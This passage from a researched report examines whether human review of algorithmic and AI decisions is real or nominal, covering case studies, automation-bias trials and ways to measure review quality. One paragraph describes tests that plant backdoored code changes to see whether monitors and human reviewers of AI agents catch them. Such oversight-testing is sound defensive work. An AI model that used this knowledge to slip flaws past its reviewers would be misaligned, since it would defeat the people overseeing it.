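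The people profiled could not demand human intervention, and Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska note in *Changing social citizenship through information technology* that profiling deprived them of a right of appeal. The campaign group Panoptykon had to go to court before it could publish the scoring rules. In 2018 Poland's Constitutional Court ruled against the system because parliament should have specified in law what data it used, not because clerks were rubber-stamping results. The government then decided to abolish the system by December 2019.

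### Spain and the UK: making agreement the easier choice

Spanish police introduced VioGén in 2007 to estimate the risk that someone who has reported a violent partner will be attacked again. An officer fills in a questionnaire, and the system calculates a risk level, which determines how much protection the police provide. The officer can raise the level if it seems too low. *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022), by the algorithm-auditing organisation Eticas, reported that officers kept the automatic result in 95% of cases.

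Spanish officers changed the result in 5% of cases, about five times as often as Polish clerks, but they did not necessarily review it five times as carefully. The police were judging a danger to life, and an officer who left a score too low might have to answer for a death. They also filled in the questionnaire behind the score, so an officer worried about a victim could reflect that in the answers and not need to override the result.

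The UK Home Office's Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases system, an immigration enforcement tool, recommends what officials should do about particular migrants. In November 2024 the Guardian reported, from training manuals obtained by the campaign group Privacy International, that officials had to explain in writing why they rejected a recommendation but could accept one by clicking a button, without giving a reason. The Home Office said that officials considered each recommendation individually. The manuals show that officials had an incentive to agree, but judging how strongly it affected them would require knowing how often they rejected recommendations.

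Figures on how often human reviewers override machine output are scarce. By November 2025, the UK government's register of algorithmic tools listed more than 100 systems, including ones for welfare fraud and tax investigations, according to the ICO. The register is useful for finding departments that have these tools, but not for working out how often their staff disagree with them. Even the Austrian court that approved AMAS seems to have had no override rate to consider.

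### When people do overrule the machine

Human review can be more than nominal. One of the best examples comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where call screeners decide which reports of child abuse or neglect the county should investigate. Since 2016 they have had a risk score for each report. The default for the highest scores is to investigate, and a screener needs a supervisor's approval to do otherwise.

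For a time, a technical fault caused the system to show some wrong scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the screeners' decisions with recalculated, correct scores. The tool influenced the screeners, whose decisions changed after it was introduced, but they were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even where departing from it required a supervisor's approval.

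This is unusually good field evidence because the errors were real and the screeners were doing their ordinary jobs. They could also check the score against other information, including what the caller had said and the county's records on the family. Cigna's doctors had no such information if, as former employees said, they never saw patients' records. However, the result comes from one county and does not show that the screeners caught every error.

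American judges have also departed from risk scores. In 2011 Kentucky began requiring judges to consider a risk assessment when deciding whether to release a defendant before trial. Reformers hoped judges would release many more low-risk people. Stevenson (2018) found in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* that the law changed how judges set bail but produced only a small increase in releases, which faded as judges returned to their old habits.

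The Kentucky judges clearly did not rubber-stamp the assessments, but they may not have reviewed them carefully either. A judge who ignores a score out of habit may give it no more thought than a clerk who always accepts it. Frequent overriding is therefore not proof of careful review. This hardly matters for the legal category, because the judge's decision is a human one either way.

The people who overruled machines in these two places had advantages over the clerks and doctors described earlier. They already decided such cases for a living, they had their own information about each one, and a judge has no supervisor who counts disagreements with the software. The Polish clerks had an override button but little time and some reason to fear using it. The contrast suggests that working conditions matter more than formal authority, but a few cases from different countries and fields cannot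 establish this.

### Why there is no overall rate

No one can say even roughly what percentage of human reviews are nominal. The evidence comes from too few places, and it reached the public in ways that favour extreme cases. ProPublica relied on leaked documents and former employees, and STAT also used internal documents. The robo-signers described their work under oath only because borrowers' lawyers questioned them. Journalists and lawyers look for the worst examples, so these cases probably exaggerate how bad a typical review is. But nominal reviews that nobody questions stay out of the record, and there may be a great many of them.

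Missing denominators are just as serious a problem. ProPublica could count Cigna's refusals but not the total number of claims the system sent to doctors, so no one can tell from its figures how often a doctor disagreed with the list. UnitedHealth has disclosed how many doctors it employs to review cases, but its memorandum does not give the number of cases each one handles, so the calculation that is so damaging for Cigna can't be repeated for UnitedHealth. Poland and Spain have override rates but no record of how long staff spent on each case or what they looked at. A rate of 1% or 5% could therefore reflect careless staff, an accurate system, or some of each.

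The answer would also depend on whether one counted companies or decisions. Suppose that 99 companies each make 100 decisions a year and review them all properly, while one large company makes 100,000 and rubber-stamps them. Only 1% of the companies review nominally, but 91% of the decisions get a nominal review. Real differences in scale can be this large. Cigna's doctors signed more refusals in two months than many small organisations will ever make. The UK survey counts businesses, so even if all of the 67% that reported significant checking told the truth, most people affected by a machine's decision could still have had a nominal review.

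When outsiders have obtained evidence of how reviewers worked in high-volume settings, they have often found that the organisation had overstated its human review, sometimes greatly. This happened with the mortgage servicers, with the employers that the ICO examined and, unless its internal documents are misleading, at Cigna. These cases are a good reason not to accept "a person checks every decision" without evidence, especially when dividing the working hours by the number of decisions leaves only seconds for each.

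## How well do reviewers catch a machine's errors?

Reviewers who read the file can still miss the machine's errors. Researchers measure how often this happens by planting known mistakes in a system's output and counting how many people notice them. The results often show *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when the available evidence shows it is wrong. But people also reject good suggestions. In Swedish breast screening, a good system with a lighter human check did better than the full human process.

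### Doctors checking a machine's drafts and diagnoses

More than 100 health systems use generative AI to help doctors answer patients' messages. In a simulation published in *npj Digital Medicine*, 20 primary care doctors in the Baltimore-Washington area reviewed 18 machine-written replies, four of which contained a significant error. According to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*, each error was missed by at least 13 doctors, and only one doctor caught all four.

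One draft had a typo in a drug's name, another gave outdated advice on Covid-19 vaccination, and a third did not address urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth concerned a child with textbook signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes. The draft was about stomach viruses, and only five doctors noticed the problem.

Depending on the error, seven to nine doctors sent the message unedited. At least 13 missed each error, so at least four others must have edited the message and left the error in. An edit is therefore weak evidence that someone checked the medical content. Afterwards, 15 of the 20 said they believed the drafts were safe to use. The study was small, and because all the doctors worked from drafts, it can't show how many mistakes they would have made writing their own replies.

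*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan in which 44 doctors diagnosed six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half of the doctors got the model's unmodified recommendations, and the other half got recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. The first group scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning and the second 73.3%, an adjusted difference of 14 percentage points. The difference was probably larger on the three cases with planted errors, since this average also includes the three cases without them.

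Reviewers who agree with a machine's wrong suggestion may have made the same mistake without it. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), 13 Spanish family doctors carried out 260 difficult consultations with simulated patients. An AI assistant generated suggestions in every consultation, but the doctors could see them in only some. When the assistant was wrong, doctors agreed with it 55.8% of the time if they saw its suggestion, and reached the same wrong diagnosis 38.8% of the time if they did not. Much of the agreement therefore came from doctors making the same mistake independently, and the difference between the two rates was not statistically significant.

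The assistant also helped overall. Doctors listed the correct diagnosis among their top three in 74.6% of consultations with it and 62.3% without it. (One of the affiliations on the paper is the company that makes the assistant.)

The best-known earlier experiment, by the radiologist Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, dates from 2023. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale, with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of studies of doctors using AI, gives the results by experience:

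| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The very experienced group had only five members, who had worked for more than 15 years on average according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023). The experiment also included far more errors than a real screening system would make, and no patient's care depended on the ratings. The experiment shows that experts can be misled, but not how often this happens in a clinic.

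Later work has found a similar problem when the machine fails to flag something. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten readers from the UK's National Health Service interpreted 60 breast examinations, once with AI prompts and once without. For the cancers the AI failed to mark, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it.

### Checking text against its source

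A person checking a summary or a legal citation often has a reliable source to compare it with. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *To Believe or Not To Believe*, tested what people need for such a comparison. Their participants judged facts that an AI system had extracted from three articles about threatened animals. On average, 30% of the system's answers were wrong. One placed a Scottish study in Alberta, Canada.

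The researchers randomly gave each participant one of three aids: the whole article, the three paragraphs that best matched the answer, or an AI-written explanation of the answer. People with the three paragraphs judged about as accurately as those with the whole article, and faster. The explanations also saved time, but people who read them were less likely to detect errors. The researchers think sending people to the whole article may work better for complex answers.

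However, the researchers had told the model to justify whatever answer it was given, and it only sometimes explained why the answer was wrong instead. A tool designed to look for faults in the answer might do better.

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, recorded what 77 people did on screen while they used a chatbot that gave plausible false information to answer a quiz, summarise an article and plan a trip. Participants who let less of the false information into their answers tended to read the task carefully first and edit what they pasted. Those who let in more of it often copied whole sections. Some of them had doubts and asked the chatbot a follow-up question, but accepted the false information anyway. These are correlations, so requiring people to read the task carefully first might not make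 them better at spotting errors.

There is less evidence on legal work. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) surveyed 380 law students in India, and those who had come across invented citations said they checked AI output more often. The survey did not measure how many errors they found, and the paper leaves practising lawyers to future research. Research on AI-written clinical notes has a similar gap. *From authoring to editing* points out that these studies focus on time and workload and do not measure whether clinicians catch the errors.

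### Overseers and discriminatory recommendations

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran a much larger experiment on whether professionals correct a biased machine. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose whom to hire or lend to. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed sums and played a game in which they could repay a loan. The professionals earned more if they picked someone who had done well.

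About a third of the professionals decided alone. Another third received recommendations from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest received them from a "generic" AI that strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers warned the last group that relying on this system might lead them to discriminate.

Professionals working alone tended to favour women. This bias disappeared when they used the fair AI, but those using the generic AI discriminated against women and Italians. Despite the warning, the professionals were just as likely to follow the discriminatory system as the fair one.

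Yet they often overrode both systems, partly to suit their own preferences. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two points higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. The machine's bias still affected the results. Frequent overrides are therefore poor protection against discrimination if they have little to do with it.

In a University of Washington experiment, participants chose three of five candidates to interview, first without AI and then with simulated recommendations that were neutral, moderately biased or severely biased. HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* reports that people's choices reflected the bias in the recommendations.

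### Why reviewers miss errors

Reviewers often have too little time, and a proper check can take longer than doing the work from scratch. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes an analysis of 146,000 conversations between patients and primary care doctors, which concluded that doctors may spend more time editing AI drafts than they would need to write the replies themselves. A doctor who has to save time with such a tool can do so only by checking less. But more time alone does not solve the problem. The doctors in Pakistan had 75 minutes for six cases, and the planted errors still misled them.

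Seeing the machine's answer first can also narrow what a reviewer considers. A doctor who reads "stomach virus" before reading the child's symptoms may look for signs that fit. Advice from people can have the same effect. Sánchez cites an experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced doctors' accuracy about as much whether they thought it came from an AI system or a human expert. A second reviewer who sees that a colleague has already approved something may be swayed too, which weakens safeguards like Uber's two-person rule for closing accounts.

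Reviewers pay less attention when errors are rare. The patient-message study suggested this as one reason for the misses, since 14 of the 18 drafts had no significant error. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua found that recruiters who worked with a low-quality AI learned to use it better and improved their performance, an effect that came mainly from experienced recruiters. He concludes that people and AI may sometimes perform best together when the AI is worse.

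A less attentive reviewer, who catches a smaller share of errors, may still let fewer through if the machine makes fewer to begin with. Suppose, with invented figures, that one system makes 20 errors in 100 cases and its reviewer catches 60% of them, leaving eight. Another makes two errors in 100 cases and its reviewer catches only 20%, but this process is much safer because fewer than two errors remain on average.

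Fluent text makes errors harder to see. A clumsy sentence may prompt a reader to look twice, but a language model can write a false statement as smoothly as a true one. This explanation fits the experiment by Irons and colleagues, in which people detected fewer errors after reading a plausible justification. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, showing doctors the model's reasoning did not undo the effect of its biased answers. Still, Sánchez notes that the studies in his review did not directly test whether fluency itself makes people more deferential.

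Reviewers may also lack the information that would expose an error. Someone who sees only three paragraphs of an article cannot notice a qualification in the fourth. By contrast, the child welfare screeners in Allegheny County had other records to compare with a faulty score. Omissions are especially hard to catch, because a cancer the software has not marked, or a symptom a draft does not mention, leaves nothing on the screen to check. A reviewer can find it only by going back to the original image or message. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to verify.

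Finally, a reviewer may spot a problem but not want to object. In follow-up interviews for the Joint Research Centre's study, hiring and banking professionals saw themselves as representing their employer and did not say they were willing to challenge its guidelines. Only 13 people, all volunteers, were interviewed, but their answers are consistent with the Polish clerks' fear of trouble with their supervisors. A course on how algorithms work will not make a clerk who keeps quiet for this reason more outspoken.

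### What has helped in trials

Warning reviewers about specific outputs has worked in at least one trial. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors with AI training evaluated six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate errors. One group saw only the recommendations. The second group was also told how accurate ChatGPT had been on a benchmark and saw a numerical rating and a coloured traffic light for each case. The second group scored 7.6 percentage points higher for diagnostic reasoning.

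The rating averaged assessments by three other language models from different families. It can direct a doctor's attention to a doubtful recommendation, but if all the models miss the same error, a green light could make the doctor less careful. The trial tested the two kinds of information together, so it can't show which of them helped.

Giving people the relevant source passages is a more modest remedy. In the study by Irons and colleagues, this saved time without reducing accuracy, at least for simple facts. A law firm could display the cited paragraph of a judgment next to each claim in a draft brief, as long as software copied the paragraph from a reliable database and did not generate it.

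Many people propose that reviewers record their own judgement before seeing the machine's, but the effect of doing so is less certain. This is a *cognitive forcing function*, a technique that makes people think before they accept an answer. Liu and colleagues note that these techniques add mental effort and can lead people to reject good advice. Sánchez also favours forming a view first, but as part of a conceptual framework whose effects nobody has estimated.

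In the study of rare blood diseases, doctors answered in stages, and after they saw a biased response from the model, their next answers often stayed the same or got worse. Having already answered did not fully protect them. The size of this effect is almost unknown, since the confidence interval for one of the odds ratios runs from about 6 to nearly 5,900. A recorded first judgement would still be useful evidence of independent thought under Colorado's first draft standard, whether or not it improves accuracy.

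Training has so far been disappointing. All the doctors in the Pakistani trial had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. The course did not prevent the harm, though it may have reduced it, since the trial had no untrained group for comparison.

Expertise in the subject seems to help more. In *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, general cardiologists who worked with AMIE, a medical language model, reported clinically significant hallucinations (invented or unsupported statements) in 6.5% of its responses. The cardiologists usually identified the hallucinations, and assessments made with the model contained fewer errors overall. Because the 6.5% figure is based on the cardiologists' own reports, it would leave out any hallucinations they missed.

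Feedback is a plausible remedy that should be properly tested. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's study complained that they never learned whether their decisions or the AI's had turned out well. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases, and clearer guidelines on when to override the AI.

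### Lighter review in Swedish breast screening

In ordinary Swedish screening, two radiologists read every mammogram. The MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to this procedure or to AI-supported screening. According to Lund University, the software gave each examination in the AI group a risk score, which determined whether one or two radiologists read it. The software also marked suspicious areas in the images.

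The interim results showed a 44% reduction in reading work, from two readings per examination to about 1.1. In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) checked whether this led to more missed cancers by counting *interval cancers*, those diagnosed between two screening rounds or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening.

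Screening with AI support detected 80.5% of the cancers, compared with 73.8% under standard double reading. The rate of false alarms was the same in both groups. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. That difference was not statistically significant, but the result showed that AI-supported screening was not worse by more than the margin the researchers had set in advance.

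Here, less human review went together with better results. Several features of the setting probably made this possible. A radiologist still read every mammogram, including the low-risk ones, whereas the British hiring managers only glanced at low-scoring applicants. The radiologists had the original image and could quickly inspect a marked area. The hospitals could also learn which cancers they had missed, while employers seldom learn that they rejected a good candidate.

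The result is consistent with Dratsch's. Radiologists may well be worse at finding the cancers that an AI system misses, but if the system helps them find a larger number of others, screening improves overall. The trial measured the whole procedure and did not test how well radiologists correct the software. It also covered only one national programme and one AI system, and did not examine deaths from breast cancer or the treatment of harmless tumours.

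Reviewers who work with a system every day may also gradually become less able to catch its errors. Sánchez describes a study of 19 experienced endoscopists in Poland, who look for adenomas (growths that can become cancerous) during colonoscopies. In procedures done without AI, they found at least one adenoma 28.4% of the time before their centres introduced AI detection, and 22.4% of the time in the three months after. The drop may reflect lost skill, but other changes over the same period could also explain it.

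### When the machine is better than the reviewer

If a system is more accurate than the person checking it, human overrides may do more harm than good. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial in which 50 doctors worked through complex written cases. Those with access to GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, and those with only conventional resources scored 74%. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Some doctors may have dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression, but the trial did not test why access to GPT-4 helped so little.

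The Joint Research Centre's experiment supports the same conclusion. Most of the professionals would have earned significantly more by always following the AI than they did by using their own judgement.

Review improves accuracy only if the reviewer corrects more errors than they introduce. In symbols, (1 − *a*) × *c* must be greater than *a* × *f*, where *a* is the share of cases the machine gets right, *c* is the share of its errors that the reviewer corrects, and *f* is the share of its right answers that the reviewer wrongly changes.

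Suppose the machine gets 95 of 100 cases right and the reviewer corrects three of the five errors. If the reviewer also changes four right answers to wrong ones, the total falls to 94. If the machine gets only 80 right, a reviewer who corrects the same 60% of errors fixes 12 cases, and could change as many as 11 right answers to wrong ones and still improve the result. Reviewers therefore have to be much more selective about when they intervene as systems get better.

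Broader research on combining people and AI supports this. A 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments by Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues found that combinations of people and AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. Combinations tended to gain when the person was better than the AI and to lose when the AI was better.

*Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* is a recent study that reports one of the more encouraging exceptions. Students who used a language model diagnosed more accurately than students without it, and more accurately than the model alone. So people who know less than a specialist can sometimes improve on a capable system's accuracy.

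The objection is strongest where all errors are about equally harmful and there is a clear right answer. But missing a child's diabetic emergency is far worse than arranging an unnecessary appointment, so a reviewer who prevents one missed emergency while causing ten unnecessary appointments may be well worth having, even though average accuracy falls.

Accuracy can also conflict with other legal duties. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, the generic hiring system was about 91% accurate by the researchers' measure and the fair one about 85%, because gender and nationality helped predict performance in their data. (They did not check the models on a separate set of applicants, so both figures may be too high.) A reviewer who overrode the generic system to avoid discriminating might make the decisions more lawful but less accurate.

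An organisation also has to know that its system is better before it can rely on this argument. The Epic Sepsis Model alerts hospital staff when a patient may have sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it before anyone had independently evaluated it. Sánchez reports that when researchers checked it against 38,455 hospital stays, it had missed two thirds of the sepsis cases, and about 88% of its alerts were false alarms. Clinicians saw the alerts one patient at a time, so they could not have worked out these error rates.

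## Which measurements show whether a review was substantive?

An override rate such as the Polish clerks' 1% means little until someone has established how often the system is wrong.

### The arithmetic of override rates

Suppose a system errs in a share *e* of cases. Reviewers correct a share *d* of these errors and wrongly change a share *f* of the correct outputs. The override rate *r* is then:

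*r* = *e* × *d* + (1 − *e*) × *f*

The second term can't be negative, so *d* can't exceed *r* / *e*. If a benefits system is wrong in 5% of cases and staff override 0.5% of its results, they catch at most 10% of the errors. In 10,000 cases there would be 500 errors and 50 overrides, so at least 450 errors would go uncorrected. If 20 of the 50 overrides replaced a right answer with a wrong one, staff would catch only 30 errors, or 6%.

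The formula also shows excessive overriding. If the same staff overrode 20% of results, they would wrongly change at least 15 of every 95 correct ones, even if they caught every error. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) therefore recommends examining individual cases as well as correction rates.

The error rate has to come from independent re-examination. A competent person decides a random sample of cases again from the original evidence, without seeing the machine's output or the first reviewer's decision. The sample must include cases in which the reviewer agreed with the machine, because an organisation that counts only the errors its reviewers reported will always conclude that they caught all of them.

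Re-examination takes many hours, even for a rough estimate. At 15 minutes a file, a second examiner needs 100 hours to check 400 files. If the examiner finds 20 errors, the estimated error rate is 5%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 3.3% to 7.6%. With an override rate of 0.5%, the most that reviewers could be catching is between 7% and 15% of errors.

The examiner also needs an agreed definition of an error. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) discusses a recruitment system that invites four of ten men to an interview but only three of ten women. The developer may consider this difference unfair while the employer's overseer may not, and it is unclear whether the overseer has to accept the developer's definition. Without an agreed definition, nobody can count the unfair results the overseer missed.

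Finding no overrides is informative only if the reviewer has handled many cases. If the true override rate is *p* and the cases are independent, the chance of no overrides in 600 cases is (1 − *p*)⁶⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.5%. A reviewer with no overrides in 600 cases therefore has a true rate below about 0.5%, with 95% confidence. With no overrides in 60 cases, the true rate could still be nearly 5%.

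A reviewer who corrects nothing in 600 cases is very probably catching fewer than a tenth of the system's errors if the system errs in 5% of cases. But if the system errs only once in 1,000 cases, even a perfect reviewer has a 55% chance of finding nothing to correct.

Regulators treat override rates as a reason to look further. The Dutch data protection authority called them a "starting point" in its consultation draft, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator seeks input on meaningful human intervention in algorithmic decisions*. Digital Government's *Practical guidelines for algorithmic decision-making* (2025) reports that the authority had produced its guidelines by the end of July 2025. Data Protection Report, a law blog, describes an early ICO position that monitoring should flag reviewers who both routinely agree with the system and cannot show that they assessed its outputs.

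### Planting known errors

An organisation can plant known mistakes, or *seeded errors*, among its real cases, much as researchers do in experiments. This measures *d* directly, so the organisation does not need to know how often the system errs. If reviewers catch 42 of 60 seeded errors, the estimated catch rate is 70%, with a 95% interval from about 57% to 80%. The organisation has to intercept any seeded errors that reviewers miss before anyone acts on them.

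Seeded errors also help to check the other figures. If reviewers really catch 70% of errors and override only 0.5% of results, the formula implies that the system errs in at most about 0.7% of cases. If re-examination then finds an error rate of 5%, the seeded errors were probably much easier to spot than the real ones, or the reviewers recognised the test.

Airports have tested screeners for many years with *threat image projection*. Software inserts a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a passenger's bag, typically for 1% to 4% of bags. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button and immediately learns whether it was a test. In the EU, screeners whose scores fall below a minimum need extra training.

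Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed about 1.2 million of these tests, taken by 728 screeners at a European airport over four years, to find how many test images are needed before differences between screeners' scores reflect ability and not luck. They measured reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between people. About 100 images per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, the usual minimum for a first indication or for comparing groups. For scores that have consequences for an individual, the recommended minimum is 0.8, and ideally more than 0.9.

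Under the Spearman–Brown formula, if a test has reliability *R*, one that is *k* times as long has reliability *kR* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*R*). Doubling 100 images to 200 therefore raises reliability from 0.7 to 0.82, and 400 images would raise it to 0.9. The number needed also depended on how hard the images were. By the last half-year, screeners were detecting so many of them that their scores had bunched near the maximum, and reaching 0.9 would have taken 728 images per screener, more than any screener had seen.

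These numbers would be hard to reach in an office. At the airport's target rate of 2.9%, a reviewer sees 100 seeded errors in about 3,450 cases, which would take a clerk who decides 20 files a day more than eight months. An organisation can still estimate a whole team's catch rate from 60 or 100 seeded errors, but it should not discipline one clerk for missing three out of five.

In the airport data, auditors also tried to smuggle real prohibited items through the checkpoint 1,184 times. Screeners with higher scores on the projected images were more likely to find these items. But screeners found only 79% of them, a lower rate than for the projected images. A team that catches 70% of seeded errors may likewise catch a smaller share of real ones.

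A catch rate also leaves out false alarms, which Buser and colleagues could not measure. A screener who rejected every bag would detect every projected gun. To estimate *f*, testers need to include cases they know to be correct and count how many the reviewer changes.

### Seeded errors in the oversight of AI

Data protection regulators have suggested similar tests. The ICO's *Human review*, part of its audit toolkit, lists "mystery shopping" with deliberately misleading information as an option. The Dutch draft recommended introducing misleading data or outputs to see whether assessors notice.

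Testing the people who oversee AI agents is still mostly a proposal. In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) propose that AI developers report the share of planted flaws, such as a code change with a hidden backdoor, that gets past both automated monitors and human reviewers. They also propose measuring how often staff override deliberately flawed proposals from AI agents when the decision is reserved for people, such as approving a large training run. Their organisation, Apollo Research, has already tested automated monitors at Anthropic and OpenAI with planted failures, but they report that nobody has published a comparable test of the human reviewers who come after those monitors.

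A combined catch rate for monitors and reviewers may not show which stage failed. Suppose the monitors pass 60% of seeded flaws to a person, who catches 70% of those. The whole process catches 42%, and a company could raise that figure by improving the monitors while its reviewers became less careful. Seeding some flaws directly in the reviewers' queue would measure the human step separately.

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) would make an AI agent's classification depend on such measurements. Its draft scheme puts an agent in tier T2 if a person approves every material action, and in the more autonomous tier T3 if it handles whole tasks and asks for help only when uncertain. If the approval logs show consistently reflexive acceptance, the agent counts as T3 even though its software requires approval each time. The evidence would include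 approval times, edit and rejection rates, and tests with harmless but incorrect proposals.

The scheme would prevent nominal approval from changing an agent's tier, but it has no thresholds yet. Hsu and colleagues leave open which patterns in approval logs indicate careful review and whether tests of complacency predict how people respond to unusual real cases. They also want labour protections and safeguards against using the measurements to punish staff.

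### Time, logs and written reasons

Comparing review times with a minimum reading time can expose some nominal reviews without test cases. A 1,200-word file takes five minutes to read at 240 words a minute, or two and a half minutes at twice that speed. A reviewer who decided the case in less time than that probably did not read the whole file. The average of 1.2 seconds reported for Cigna's PxDx system is too short even for the faster reader.

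Averages can also hide very short reviews. A reviewer who completes 20 cases in 20 minutes might spend one minute on each, or three seconds on each of 19 and just over 19 minutes on the last. An auditor needs the time spent on each case, and has to count batch approvals as batches.

A short review time does not always mean the review was nominal. A single document may settle a case, for example if an application arrived after the deadline, or the reviewer may have read the file the day before. A long review time is even weaker evidence of a substantive review, because the recorded time includes interruptions such as phone calls.

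Logs of the documents a reviewer opened can help show whether a review was substantive. If a refusal depends on a medical report and the reviewer never opened it, the reviewer cannot have considered it, unless they saw a copy elsewhere. A file that the reviewer first opened after recording the decision cannot have informed it either. But a log doesn't show whether the reviewer read a document or just left it on the screen, and it doesn't record a colleague's advice or the use of a printed copy.

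Written reasons can show whether a reviewer used the evidence. A reviewer could write "I agree with the assessment" about any file. A reason such as "The missed payment in March followed a hospital stay, but the applicant also missed four payments in the previous year" is much better evidence of a substantive review, especially if the machine's output did not mention the hospital stay. An auditor can check such details against the file and search for identical wording across cases. Some repetition is reasonable, because similar cases often have similar reasons.

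Reasons are also imperfect evidence, because a reviewer may accept the machine's answer immediately and then look for facts to justify it. If the organisation asks for reasons only when staff disagree with the machine, as the UK Home Office's immigration tool did, it collects no evidence about the agreements, where nominal review is most likely. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends requiring reasons for agreement as well as disagreement, and auditing a sample of the agreements.

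### Decisions with and without the machine's output

An organisation can measure how much a machine's output influences its reviewers by hiding that output in a random selection of cases. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analyses an experiment of this kind in Dane County, Wisconsin. A judge had to decide whether people who had been arrested should be released on a signature alone or required to post cash bail. A risk assessment tool produced a recommendation in every case, but the judge saw it only in cases chosen at random.

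The judge's decision differed from the tool's recommendation in 30.1% of the 943 cases where the recommendation was hidden from the judge, and in 24.5% of the 948 where it was visible. Seeing the recommendation therefore influenced the judge, but about four fifths of the disagreement remained. A judge who was rubber-stamping the tool would have departed from almost none of the visible recommendations.

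This comparison measures the machine's influence on reviewers, but influence doesn't imply carelessness, because a reviewer who sees good advice should sometimes follow it. The study of Spanish family doctors compared the two groups in cases where the machine was wrong, which is more revealing.

Often nobody can tell which decisions were wrong. If a judge requires cash bail, no one can observe whether the person would have returned to court without it. Ben-Michael and colleagues could still estimate the difference in error rates between cases where the judge saw a tool's recommendation and cases where the judge did not, because the cases were assigned at random. They found that the recommendations did not significantly improve the judge's decisions, and that following the tool alone would have tended to produce worse ones.

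Hiding the machine's output from reviewers takes staff time, and it may be unacceptable where the machine prevents serious harm. A less time-consuming alternative is to have reviewers record a provisional decision before they see the output. The organisation can then track how often they change their decisions and in which direction. But a reviewer who knows that the machine's answer is about to appear may enter the first thing that comes to mind.

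### Measuring favourable and unfavourable results separately

A single rate can hide large differences between kinds of decision. The published counts from Dane County make it possible to calculate the judge's disagreement separately for harsh and lenient recommendations:

| The tool's recommendation | Judge disagreed, recommendation hidden | Judge disagreed, recommendation visible |
|---|---|---|
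| Cash bail | 57% (195 of 344) | 48% (162 of 335) |
| Release on a signature | 15% (89 of 599) | 11% (70 of 613) |
| All cases | 30% (284 of 943) | 24% (232 of 948) |

The judge departed from nearly half of the visible recommendations for cash bail but from only about one in nine of those for release. The same gap exists where the recommendations were hidden, so it arose mostly because the judge was more lenient than the tool. It does not mean that the judge read the release recommendations less carefully.

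Averages are more misleading when reviewers give less attention to people who are about to lose something. In the ICO's example, hiring managers weigh up successful candidates but reject low scorers with a click, and the average review time across all candidates would still look adequate. Tests that plant errors for reviewers to find should also include both wrongful approvals and wrongful refusals. Suppose a lender's staff catch 27 of 30 wrongful approvals, which would cost the lender money, but only nine of 30 wrongful refusals. Their overall catch rate is 60%, but their rate for wrongful refusals is 30%.

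Error rates and override rates may also need to be measured separately for different groups of people. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) describes a system for assessing job applicants in which the main risk is that automatic transcription makes more errors for certain applicants. If the overall error rate is 5% but the rate for one small group is 20%, an overall override rate that seems adequate could leave most of that group's errors uncorrected.

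### How people can game the measures

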